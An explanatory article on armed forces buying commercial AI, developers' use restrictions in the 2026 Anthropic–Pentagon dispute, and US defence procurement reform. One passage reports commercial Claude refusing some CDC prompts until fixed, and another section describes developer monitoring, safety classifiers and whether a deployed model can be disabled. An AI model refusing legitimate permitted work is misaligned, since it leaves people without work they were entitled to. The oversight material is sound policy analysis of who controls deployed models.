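# Military use of commercial AI and whether developers' use restrictions can hold

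## Military buyers, commercial AI developers and the question between them

Military use of commercial AI means armed forces buying and using artificial intelligence that private companies developed mainly for civilian customers. The companies usually sell it under a contract or published policy that prohibits certain uses. This causes difficulty when a military depends on the product and then wants the restrictions removed. The company can agree, or it can refuse and risk losing the military's business. If it refuses, the government can accept the refusal, buy from another company or try to force the company to comply.

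In early 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, refused to let the U.S. Department of Defense use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department is better known as the Pentagon, and since September 2025 the government has also called it the Department of War. A lawsuit followed, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed public account of how such a model reaches a military and what its developer can do afterwards.

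Anthropic's two conditions are use restrictions, which are limits a developer sets on what customers may do with its product, by policy, contract, licence or technical means. Similarly, a car-hire agreement may forbid customers to drive off paved roads, whether or not the firm has fitted a tracker that would detect it.

### What the companies sell

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer, unlike specialised systems that serve one function. Claude is a general-purpose AI of the kind called a large language model. Its developer trained it on an enormous quantity of data, from which it learned patterns in language that it uses to reply to whatever the user types. With access to other software, it can also act without the user directing every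 step, for instance by searching a database and writing up the results.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that the weights determine the model's output for a given input. During training, the developer's computers process examples, up to trillions of word fragments for a large language model, and adjust the weights to bring the outputs closer to an objective the developer has chosen. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

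Copying that file costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A large defence ministry could afford that, though specialised staff and computing capacity are harder to get because the companies already have so much of both. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the United States as a major customer for a technology "it did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

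One model can serve very different kinds of work because the underlying operations are the same. A supply clerk can give the model two hundred invoices and ask for a table of names, dates and amounts, with inconsistent invoices flagged. An intelligence analyst can give it two hundred intercepted messages and ask for a table of names, dates and places. An officer planning strikes can then ask it to rank those places against a list of criteria. All three use the same model weights, but the data, instructions, surrounding software and uses of the answers differ.

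Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the national security uses of its models, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Military AI started out much narrower. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) traces its growth from computer vision tools, which pick out objects in images, to systems that combine data, support targeting and help with planning.

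The seller of a narrow tool knows roughly what the buyer will do with it, but a restriction on a general model has to name a purpose, and the purpose often isn't clear from the request. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Anthropic wanted to rule out spying on Americans through the location records, financial information and other large datasets that the military buys on the commercial market. Individual requests made as part of that spying might look much like ordinary clerical work.

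Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A pickup truck, for example, can carry a builder's timber or a militia's machine gun. Bowne (2023) calls AI the quintessential case in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. Developers deal with this partly by selling different versions on different terms. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the issue. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has looser terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 these terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

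### Where the model runs

Most customers send prompts over a network to a model running on servers that the developer owns or rents, and they never hold the model's weights. The developer can therefore record prompts, filter them before they reach the model, replace the model with a newer one or close the customer's account.

At the other extreme, a developer makes a model open-weight by publishing its weights for anyone to download. According to the NTIA, users can then retrain the model on their own data and can remove its safeguards in the process. They can also run it on their own machines without sharing anything with the developer, which appeals to organisations with secrets. The NTIA also notes that the developer cannot see what users do with the model or take it back.

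In classified deployments of Claude, the weights stay private, but Anthropic has very little access to the systems that hold them. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Claude was running in Amazon's government cloud by November 2024, including the regions reserved for Secret and Top Secret material. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the following facts as undisputed. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The model is static, so to change it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

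OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models also run in a cloud for classified work, but the company operates its own safety stack there, meaning the safety training, filters and monitoring in and around the model. It can update the classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and suspect), and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI argues that this lets it verify for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits. Outsiders have no good way to check this because, as a University of Oxford commentary points out, nobody has published the full contract, and OpenAI's statement does not explain how much of the classified traffic its staff can see.

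Both companies' models run on cloud servers, so the word "cloud" doesn't distinguish them. The important difference is who operates the software around the model.

| Arrangement | Can the developer see how the customer uses the model? | Can it change or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the model as a service | Yes, as far as the contract and secrecy rules allow | Yes, though doing so may breach the contract |
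| Customer's side runs a closed copy, as with Claude Gov | No | No; it can offer or withhold the next version |
| Anyone can download the weights | No | No |

In the middle row, the developer still has some leverage because a static copy becomes outdated, and a military that wants the newer model has to return to the company that trains it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warns that a supplier's policies, update decisions or withdrawal can change what a military is able to decide in practice. A military using a closed copy faces that risk mostly at the next upgrade, while one using a hosted service can face it at any time.

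### Who controls what

The developer decides how to train the model, who may have it and on what terms. The cloud provider owns the data centres, including those the government has approved for secret material. An integrator builds another company's model into a system that soldiers or analysts use, and may be the party that signed the developer's terms. Anthropic's platform partners, for example, had accepted its usage policy for Pentagon work. A restriction can therefore affect a military unit through a contract the unit has never seen.

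The military buyer controls who has access to the AI, what data they feed in, and what they do with the output. On a closed network, the buyer may be the only party that knows how the AI is being used.

Congress controls the Pentagon's funding and can legislate on its use of AI. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Congress had passed narrower measures on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on these weapons, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous systems it approves and deploys. Congress could go further by turning the directive into law, requiring more notice or cutting off funds for particular uses.

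Courts act only when someone sues, and they can then interpret a contract or strike down a government penalty. They are unlikely to make a military keep a supplier it no longer wants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor.

### How a government buys

A government purchase starts with a requirement, an official statement of what some part of the government needs. The buying office then usually invites companies to compete, compares their offers and signs a contract with one or more. The contract sets the price, duration and each side's rights, so this is the natural time to settle use restrictions. Delivery follows, and when the contract runs out, the government renews it, holds a new competition or lets it lapse.

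The classic defence contract specifies the product in advance, which is an awkward fit for AI because a developer may not know what its model will be able to do in a year. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they prefer contracts they can negotiate quickly and revise as the work proceeds. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the Pentagon seeks intellectual property rights that would let it modify and upgrade an AI system with or without the contractor's participation.

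In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though the government need not spend the full amount. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. Officials had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work.

Delays of that length are one source of reliance, the condition in which a military would lose capability, time or money if a supplier left or the government removed it. Reliance changes the bargaining over restrictions. Before signing, a buyer who dislikes a condition can pick another product. Two years later, the buyer can still switch, but doing so may require retraining staff, rebuilding software and waiting for a new round of security approvals.

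Either side can end the relationship early. US government contracts commonly let the government terminate them for its own convenience, and OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts these ordinary ways of ending a contract with the Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic a national security risk. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses the fear that a supplier might abandon the military. According to Nguyen, it requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, and says agencies should bring in several rival suppliers quickly so that none becomes a choke point.

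### Valid, enforceable, legitimate

Arguments about use restrictions tend to conflate three questions. One is whether a restriction legally binds the customer, which depends on what the customer agreed to and whether the law allows such a term. The 2026 litigation over Anthropic has not settled that question, because the judges were ruling on the government's penalty against the company. The district court set aside the penalty in August, an appeals panel upheld a parallel measure in September, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the appeal as ongoing in November.

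A use restriction can be legally valid even when the developer has no practical way to enforce it. The district court described Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov as a purely contractual limit, which the company had no technical means to enforce. Some open-weight models come with licences that forbid certain behaviour, and the NTIA notes that these can also be hard to enforce. Conversely, a developer that hosts its model could cut off a customer it had promised to serve, and the cut-off would work even if a court later held it to be a breach of contract.

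Another question is whether a private company should set the limit at all. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of a technology the mission depends on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon but defended the limits, largely by arguing that the company knows where its models fail. Nguyen would give the authority to Congress, and someone who thinks a particular restriction is wise could still agree with him.

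The Pentagon's case against Anthropic mixed a question of technical control with one of legitimacy. In its memorandum, the Pentagon argued that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and that Anthropic's terms constrained the military beyond what the law required. The district court found nothing in the record to support the first claim. That finding does not settle the second, because a company that cannot switch off a model may still have no right to tell a military how to use it.

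## From funding technology to buying commercial products

For much of the Cold War, the Pentagon paid companies to develop its most advanced equipment and specified in detail how they should build it. These suppliers had little room to set conditions on how the military used the equipment. AI developers have more room, partly because they built their models with private money for other customers. They also benefit from US procurement law, which since 1994 has directed agencies to buy commercial products where they can. The rules for software direct agencies to accept the seller's ordinary licence.

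### Spin-off and spin-on

Spin-off is the movement of military research into civilian markets, and spin-on is the military's adoption of technology that companies developed for civilians. Both terms describe the direction in which technology moves, whereas "dual-use" means that a product has both military and civilian uses. Most of the famous dual-use technologies have moved in both directions.

Semiconductors started as something close to spin-off. In the early 1960s the Minuteman missile programme bought integrated circuits when they were still too expensive for most civilian products, and such orders helped manufacturers lower the price. Civilian demand then outgrew the military's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Costello's Action Plan*, the armed forces had once been the industry's main customers but bought only 3 percent of its chips by the late 1980s. In 1986 the Packard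 Commission, a presidential panel on defence management, found that a microchip made to military specifications typically cost three to ten times as much as its commercial counterpart and lagged three to five years behind it.

The US Air Force led the development of the GPS satellites for military navigation, and companies then made receivers for surveyors and sailors. When the 1991 Gulf War began, the US military was short of its own receivers and bought thousands of commercial ones.

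The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded from the late 1960s. Universities, civilian agencies and companies expanded it, and some of those companies later built the cloud data centres where the Pentagon now runs classified software. Rockets are even harder to classify. Several early American satellite launchers were adapted ballistic missiles. Decades later, SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 and sold launches to commercial satellite operators, and in 2015 the Air Force certified the rocket to carry national security satellites. This was only partly spin-on, because NASA money as well as private investment had paid for the rocket's development.

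AI also has partly military origins, since US defence agencies funded a good deal of early AI research. But Bowne contrasts it with earlier military technologies because industry now pays for most of its development, and for civilian uses. The origin of the ideas matters less in bargaining over use restrictions than who paid for the current product and how many other customers want it.

### Who pays for research

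The National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026) gives each sector's spending on US research and development since 1953. The following shares are calculated from those figures. Universities, non-profit organisations and state governments supplied the rest.

| Year | Business share of US research funding | Federal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 43% | 55% |
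| 1964 | 31% | 67% |
| 1980 | 49% | 47% |
| 1994 | 59% | 36% |
| 2000 | 69% | 25% |
| 2024 (estimate) | 75% | 19% |

Business overtook the federal government in research funding in 1980. Federal spending kept growing in dollars, from $12.8 billion in 1964 to an estimated $185.9 billion in 2024, but business spending grew much faster and reached $743 billion. Federal funding fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2024, while business funding rose from under 1 percent in the 1960s to 2.54 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). The centre warns that some companies recently tightened what they count as research, so the newest figures don't compare exactly with older ones.

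These totals can understate the government's role, because about two-thirds of US research spending goes on turning existing knowledge into products, which is mostly a business activity. The federal government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2024, with 40 percent against 34 percent for business. The Pentagon committed about $98 billion to research and development that year. Defence's share of the federal research budget has fallen from about 85 percent in the Sputnik era to 49 percent today, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), which attributes the change mainly to the growth of civilian research, especially in medicine.

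The Pentagon's position has weakened most clearly in software. The National Science Board reports that 42 percent of US business research spending in 2023 went into software, including software embedded in other products. That amount far exceeds the Pentagon's entire research budget.

### The reforms of 1986 to 1996

The Packard Commission began work amid press stories about overpriced spare parts, but concluded that delay was a much bigger problem. Major weapon systems took ten to fifteen years to develop, so their technology was often obsolete when it reached the troops. The commission cited a comparison with four commercial projects: the IBM 360 computer, the Boeing 767, an AT&T telephone switch and a Hughes communications satellite. Each was about as complex as a major weapon system but took roughly half as long to develop.

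Part of the problem was the specifications, which typically ran to thousands of pages for a major programme. Competing companies could suggest improvements within the specification but had little encouragement to depart from it, even where a small loss of performance would have saved a lot of money. The commission wanted to make commercial products the default, so that a programme manager would need a waiver to buy a military version when a commercial one was available. It thought this rule could apply to goods as different as computer software, bath towels and steak sauce.

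The commission also addressed technical data, the drawings and other information needed to make or repair a product. The Pentagon had been demanding unlimited rights to this data so that it could invite rival manufacturers to bid. The commission recommended that where a company had developed a product with its own money, the government should ask only for the data it needed to install, operate and maintain the product, even if the government was the only customer.

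A few years later, the Defense Science Board's *Use of Commercial Components in Military Equipment* reported that the Pentagon had been slow to act on the recommendations about commercial products, "despite overwhelming verbal support". *Acquisition Reform* (1994), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the Pentagon had been trying to reduce its reliance on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success.

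William Perry, who had directed the Packard Commission's work on procurement, was Secretary of Defense by 1994. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (29 June 1994), he told the armed services to describe the performance they wanted and leave the design to the supplier. A buyer of radios, for example, would specify the range and the temperatures the radio had to survive, but not how the factory should solder it. Where a performance description was impractical, the buyer was to use a civilian standard. Military specifications became a last resort that required a waiver.

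Perry's new policy left considerable room for military specifications, although the National Academies later noted that many people read it as an order to abolish them altogether. Buyers needed no waiver to reorder items already in the inventory, and the policy concentrated on new systems, major modifications and upgrades. In January 1996 Perry extended the effort to existing contracts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Single Process Initiative Policy* (1996) describes a procedure for changing all the contracts at a factory together, so that a company no longer had to follow several different specifications for similar work.

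Perry's memorandum was an internal instruction, and its last paragraph stated that outsiders could not enforce it in court. Later in 1994, Congress created a stronger obligation with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act (FASA). It required agencies to prefer commercial products as far as practicable and to research the market before writing new specifications or inviting bids on larger contracts.

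In 1996 Congress passed the legislation now known as the Clinger-Cohen Act. It broadened the exemption of commercial product sellers from giving the government certified cost data, and it let agencies try simpler procedures for commercial purchases of up to $5 million. It also ended the General Services Administration's central control over federal computer purchases, which left agencies freer to choose their own systems.

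### What counts as commercial, and how Palantir used the law

A product can qualify as commercial even if it has never had a private buyer. The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) sets out the definition then in force, which required a product to be "of a type" that private organisations or the public customarily use for non-governmental purposes. The seller also had to have sold, leased or licensed it to the general public, or offered to do so. A product remained commercial after modifications customary in the market, or minor ones made for the government that didn't significantly alter its civilian function. Regulations at the time used the term "commercial item", which the government has since divided into commercial products and commercial services.

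An ordinary chatbot subscription clearly fits this definition. A version that the developer has retrained for intelligence agencies may not, depending on whether the retraining counts as minor.

If a product might qualify, FASA requires the agency to consider whether the product could meet the need as it stands, with modifications, or if the agency reasonably changed its own requirements. An agency therefore can't rule out commercial products simply by writing a requirement that none of them meets.

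For two decades hardly anyone tested this preference in court. In 2016 Palantir, a data-analysis company, sued over the Army's plans to replace the data architecture of its main intelligence system, which combines information from many sensors and databases. Palantir had been marketing its Gotham platform to companies and government agencies since 2009. It argued that the Army could buy the core of the new system and add specialised applications, instead of paying a contractor to build all of it.

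The Federal Circuit found that the Army's own advisers had told it as much. In July 2014 a market study it had commissioned from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, recommended starting with a commercial cloud and a commercial data platform. That December, Army staff judged Palantir capable of handling the data management and partly capable of data fusion (merging information from different sources). In July 2015 an Army analysis again favoured a mixture of commercial and custom software. Yet a market research report the same month concluded that the Army could not buy the system as a commercial product. The report listed three features as unavailable, without explaining why or addressing whether a company could modify an existing product to provide them.

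In December 2015 the Army invited bids from companies to act as sole architect, developer and integrator of the system. Wilson (2018), in *Army Wrongly Ignored Palantir In $206M Deal, Fed. Circ. Says*, put the purchase at $206 million. Palantir protested to GAO and lost. It then went to the Court of Federal Claims, which barred the Army from awarding the contract. The Federal Circuit upheld that injunction in September 2018.

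The judges acknowledged that agencies have wide discretion in procurement and that no law obliged the Army to document its decision about commercial products. But the record had to show a rational decision, and they found none. The Army therefore had to consider commercial products properly before awarding a contract, though it did not have to buy Gotham. This requirement gives a technology company a way to challenge its exclusion. A separate rule governs the conditions attached to any product an agency buys.

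### How a seller's licence enters a military contract

The Federal Acquisition Regulation is the main rulebook for federal purchases. Its *12.212 Computer software* requires agencies to acquire commercial software under the licence the seller customarily provides to the public, as long as that licence is consistent with federal law and otherwise satisfies the government's needs. The defence counterpart, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy*, sets almost the same rule, with exceptions for licences that conflict with federal procurement law or fail to meet users' needs.

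Suppose a company sells software that searches photographs for a particular face, and its standard licence forbids searching for people without a court order. The condition could reach an Army unit as follows:

1. The Army researches the market and decides that the software is a commercial product that would suit the unit.
2. The contracting officer, who is the official with authority to bind the government, compares the licence with federal law and with what the unit needs to do.
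3. If the officer finds no conflict, the licence goes into the contract, usually as an addendum. If the unit does need to search without court orders, the officer can negotiate a change or look for another product.
4. Once the contract is in force, the government has only the rights that the licence gives it. It can obtain more only if the company agrees.
5. If the unit then searches for someone without a court order, the government has breached its contract, and the company can claim damages.

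The condition can apply without anyone in the Army approving of it, as long as the company uses the same licence for everyone and the buyer doesn't object. Sellers draft their terms with this in mind. For example, *Government End Users*, a notice from the printer manufacturer Lexmark, cites both the civilian and the defence rules and states that the government receives only the rights in the company's standard licence.

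One of the two exceptions is a conflict with federal law, which a court can identify. For example, software licences often require the customer to cover the seller's legal losses without limit, but federal agencies generally can't promise to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. The other exception depends on the government's needs, which the agency largely defines and can define broadly. An agency that insists on a right to "any lawful use" is in effect saying that no licence with narrower terms will meet its needs.

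A dispute over translation software shows how broadly the default can apply. The Army's 2nd Brigade Combat Team paid CiyaSoft $98,000 for 20 single-user licences to English-Dari translation software, according to JD Supra's *ASBCA's Landmark Holdings in CiyaSoft*. The contract was little more than a standard government form, and the contracting officer did not try to negotiate licence terms. CiyaSoft had put its terms inside the software box, as Crowell & Moring's *Commercial License Terms May Govern Even Without Contracting Officer Knowledge* (2018) recounts. CiyaSoft later claimed that the Army had used more copies than it had paid for.

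The Army replied, among other things, that the written contract didn't say how it should protect the software. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between the military and its contractors, ruled against the Army in June 2018 in *CiyaSoft Corporation*, in an opinion by McNulty. Its central holding, quoted by the blog SmallGovCon, is that a commercial licence can bind the government even if officials neither negotiated it nor saw it before the software arrived, provided that its terms are those the seller customarily gives other buyers and don't violate federal law.

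Sellers would be unwise to rely heavily on this. A federal court in Texas had earlier suggested that the Pentagon needs at least some notice of a licence before the terms can bind it. *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses* advises companies to get the contracting officer's signature, because an ordinary soldier or analyst who clicks "I agree" usually has no power to commit the government. CiyaSoft's case also concerned a familiar kind of licence dispute, over the number of copies in use. The reasoning could extend to a limit on purpose, such as a ban on surveillance, but the board did not have to decide that. The board can also award a company money but cannot order the military to stop using the software.

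The licence rule also applies only to ordinary procurement contracts. Much of the Pentagon's newer business with technology companies uses agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from most procurement rules, so the parties negotiate the licence themselves.

### What the reforms achieved

Early reports of success mostly described changes in procedure. In November 1994 the Department of Defense announced that it had adopted more than 1,200 commercial standards since February. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the Pentagon was working to eliminate more than 30,000 military-unique specifications, the kind that had produced $300 hammers and a 700-page contract for chocolate-chip cookies, and expected to save close to $1 billion a year. The savings figure was a forecast, and the number of specifications removed doesn't show how much the Pentagon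 saved.

The Palantir case offers some evidence on speed. While the Army was planning a six-year development contract, Palantir told the Army that the Marine Corps already had 25 deployments of Palantir's software, with over 15,000 accounts at peak use. This was the company's account of its own product, so it doesn't establish that Gotham would have done everything the Army wanted. But Marines were using Gotham before the Army's replacement system existed.

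Prices are where the reforms attracted most criticism. GAO's *Contract Management* (1999) examined 65 purchases of commercial products for which the Pentagon had only one supplier. In 33 of them, officials had done no more than compare the offer with the seller's price list or with what the government had paid before. They accepted the price in 30 of those cases. Officials who looked further, for instance at sales to other customers or at cost information, obtained a reduction in 13 of the other 32. Some of the prices they accepted look hard to defend:

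| Part | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Generator adapter kit | $1,129 (1989) | $7,320 (1998) |
| Engine vane for KC-135 aircraft | $300 (1995) | $1,307 (1996) |
| Wiring harness for C-130 aircraft | $91 (1994) | $453 (1996) |

Inflation explains very little of this. The kit's price rose more than sixfold while consumer prices rose by about a third. The Air Force could have bought the engine vanes for less under an existing non-commercial contract, but the contracting officer thought it would be inappropriate to use it. In another case, the government didn't need wing components for 19 months but paid a catalogue price that assumed delivery within 10 days.

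GAO said it could not tell whether better analysis would have led to lower prices. It also found that one buying office had negotiated 61 percent off the catalogue price of about 8,000 engine parts by accepting slower delivery. Commercial buying could therefore produce a good price, but only if an official had the time and information to bargain.

The 1996 exemption for commercial products made cost data harder to get. In 2006 the Department of Defense's inspector general criticised an $860 million contract with Hamilton Sundstrand for spare parts for aircraft and other weapon systems. Air Force negotiators had treated nearly all the parts as commercial, which excused the company from submitting cost data even though it faced no competition. They then judged the prices mainly against earlier government prices that auditors had already found unreasonable. *Commercial Item Contracting Scam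 Continues*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, argues that the reform deprived officials of the evidence they need when there is only one seller.

Industry replies that the government never fully adopted the reforms. Arnold & Porter's *The Federal Circuit Addresses Commercial Item* (2018) observes that compliance rules for commercial purchases had multiplied in the 24 years since FASA, and that agencies often still used other procedures to acquire things readily available on the market. The Army's treatment of Palantir fits that description. *Commercial Items and Pricing*, from the defence industry association NDIA, defends the broad "of a type" definition and welcomes a different remedy, a team of Pentagon specialists who help buyers assess commercial prices.

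More specialists would probably have helped with the adapter kits and engine vanes. They would help less when a seller has no rival, because a buyer who knows the price is too high still can't go elsewhere. The licence rule can also leave the government dependent on one seller. A software company need not hand over technical information that it doesn't normally give the public, and without that information the government will struggle to hire anyone else to maintain or modify the product. The Packard Commission accepted this drawback because it wanted companies to keep investing in new technology and selling it to the military. It relied on competition to keep prices reasonable, and a buyer who wants to refuse a licence condition also depends on competition.

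## Contracts made to attract technology companies

The reforms of the 1990s required federal agencies to prefer commercial products, but many technology companies still avoided selling to the Pentagon. They objected mostly to the accounting, paperwork and delays of defence contracts. Congress and the Pentagon responded by expanding the use of agreements called other transactions, which are exempt from most procurement rules and let the two sides negotiate most of the terms, including what the military may do with the product.

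### Why companies stayed away

Many defence contracts require a company to follow the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how it records costs and assigns them to each contract. Officials can then check that the government is paying only for its own work. A software company that charges all its customers the same subscription has little other reason to keep its books this way. Purchases of commercial products are generally exempt, but work to build something new for the military may not be. Many of the AI executives Bowne interviewed said they would not bid on a contract that required these standards. One said a lot of companies run separate federal and commercial businesses mainly to keep the accounts apart.

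Intellectual property was another common worry. An AI developer's models and training methods may be most of its value, so it has good reason to resist the Pentagon's requests for rights to them. Bowne's interviewees mostly trusted the Pentagon not to steal their work, though they said theft was a common fear with commercial customers. They had more trouble with the Pentagon's complex rules.

They also complained about slow awards. Start-ups said they couldn't afford to wait more than six months for a contract. A director at a very large technology company described an award that took several years, by which time the proposed hardware was so old that the company no longer wanted to supply it. Losing bidders can also protest an award, a process that adds delay and has no equivalent in commercial sales.

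The Pentagon starts preparing each budget about two years before it can spend the funds, so an office that finds a useful product this year may not have the money to buy it in quantity until the year after next, even if it wants to move quickly.

### The valley of death

The "valley of death" is the gap between a successful prototype and a large-scale purchase. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees finishes a trial for the Air Force. The users like the software, but nobody included it in the budget, and the next budget that could include it begins in 18 months. The company has to pay its staff from other income until then, or give up on the Air Force.

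Small awards can make this worse by keeping a company interested in a customer that never buys much. One chief executive told Bowne that companies that depend on occasional small defence grants would eventually fail, and that the Pentagon would be to blame. Large companies can wait longer because they have other customers.

### How an other transaction works

Other transactions take their name from the statute, which allows transactions "other than" contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), Congress first gave the Pentagon's advanced research agency temporary authority to use them for research in 1989. It later made the authority permanent, extended it to the whole department and added prototypes and production. A 2017 provision, printed as a note in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype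 projects*, required the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for other transactions in science, technology and prototyping programmes.

Section 4021 of Title 10 covers research, and Section 4022 covers prototypes and the production that may follow. "Prototype" here includes a proof of concept or a new military application of commercial technology. A company that has already sold its software to thousands of customers may still qualify, as long as the Pentagon is testing it for a new purpose.

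A prototype agreement must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- The companies share the cost with the government.
- A senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A nontraditional contractor is one that, in the past year, has not performed a defence contract fully subject to the Cost Accounting Standards. The definition does not depend on size, and GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional.

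If a company wins a prototype agreement through competition and completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can buy the product from it without holding another competition, using either an ordinary contract or a follow-on other transaction agreement. This should shorten the gap between prototype and purchase, known as the valley of death, but the Pentagon still needs money budgeted for the purchase.

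The government uses a commercial solutions opening to find a company to contract with. It publishes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions, instead of specifying the product it wants. The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit in Mountain View, California, in 2015 to work with Silicon Valley technology companies, and the unit introduced its version of the process in 2016.

### One purchase from start to finish

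GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes both the general procedure and several purchases. One of them, Cyber Threat Telemetry, was for U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. It went roughly as follows:

1. **Problem.** The unit's staff work with the military customer to define the problem and check that companies already sell something that might solve it. Cyber Command wanted to know more about malicious activity online, and commercial data looked like a promising source. The project documents recorded that the command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and a later purchase.
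2. **Solicitation.** The unit publishes a short problem statement. Companies have about ten days to reply, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides.
3. **Pitch.** The unit invites the most promising companies to present their ideas. It then asks the successful ones for full proposals and negotiates agreements with them, aiming to finish within 60 to 90 days of receiving the first submissions. It made the awards for this project in 2021.
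4. **Prototype.** The unit normally allows 12 to 24 months for this stage. The project had four prototypes, for which the government had committed $3.4 million by September 2023. The companies had finished all of them by early 2023.
5. **Production.** By September 2024, three of the four prototypes had led to production awards from Cyber Command. The companies had already competed at the prototype stage, so the law did not require them to compete again.

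The whole process took about three years. A small underwater drone for the Navy took much longer. Two companies finished prototypes in 2019 with a combined $16.9 million in government funding, but the Navy did not award one of them a production contract until 2023, and the other was still waiting for one. Cyber Command's early commitment to pay for production probably helped its project, since officials at the Defense Innovation Unit said a lack of long-term funding was one reason working prototypes do not reach production.

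The unit also missed its 90-day target on 85 percent of its awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023, and GAO put the average time at about 172 days. That is close to the six months that start-ups told Bowne was too long for them to wait.

### Compared with an ordinary contract

The table compares a prototype other transaction with an ordinary contract for a product that does not count as commercial. An ordinary contract for a commercial product has some of the same exemptions as the other transaction, especially from cost disclosure.

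| | Ordinary contract | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Time from solicitation to receiving proposals, by one official's estimate | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Price disclosure | Regulations often require detailed cost data | The parties decide what the company must disclose |
| Audit | Standard clauses give government auditors access to the company's records | Access depends largely on the agreement |
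| Who writes the terms | Regulations supply most of the clauses | The parties negotiate them, apart from terms that other federal laws require |
| Who can end it early | The government; the company generally can't | Some agreements let either side withdraw |

Other transactions can save time, but they don't always. GAO reviewed 18 weapons programmes that used prototype other transactions and found that awards took from about one month to 16 months. Officials on several programmes said the agreements had saved time overall, in one case by having companies present their proposals in person. But the Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that other transactions are always faster, because negotiating every term from scratch can take longer than accepting standard ones.

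The government gives up information in return for this flexibility. One official who had used an other transaction agreement for production thought an ordinary contract would have got the government a better deal, because the company would have had to reveal more about its costs. Ten of the 18 programmes had switched or planned to switch to ordinary contracts after the prototype stage, partly for this reason. These programmes were mostly for missiles, artillery and satellites. The Pentagon has more often used other transaction agreements for production to buy software and modified commercial products, so the preference for ordinary contracts may be weaker in AI.

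### What the government can and can't count

Pentagon spending through other transactions for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2021 total included $3.4 billion for developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Spending fell to about $12 billion in 2022, then rose again. Prototypes accounted for 90 percent of the money from 2021 to 2024.

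The Defense Innovation Unit has the best data on what happens to prototypes. It awarded 450 prototype agreements from fiscal 2016 to 2023, worth about $1.7 billion, and GAO reports that 62 of them led to production. The unit puts its success rate at 51 percent, but it counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. Measured against all 450 agreements, the rate is 14 percent. That understates the unit's success, because some agreements were still running and the unit often tests several prototypes when the military needs only one. The production awards have a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, but the military may buy less.

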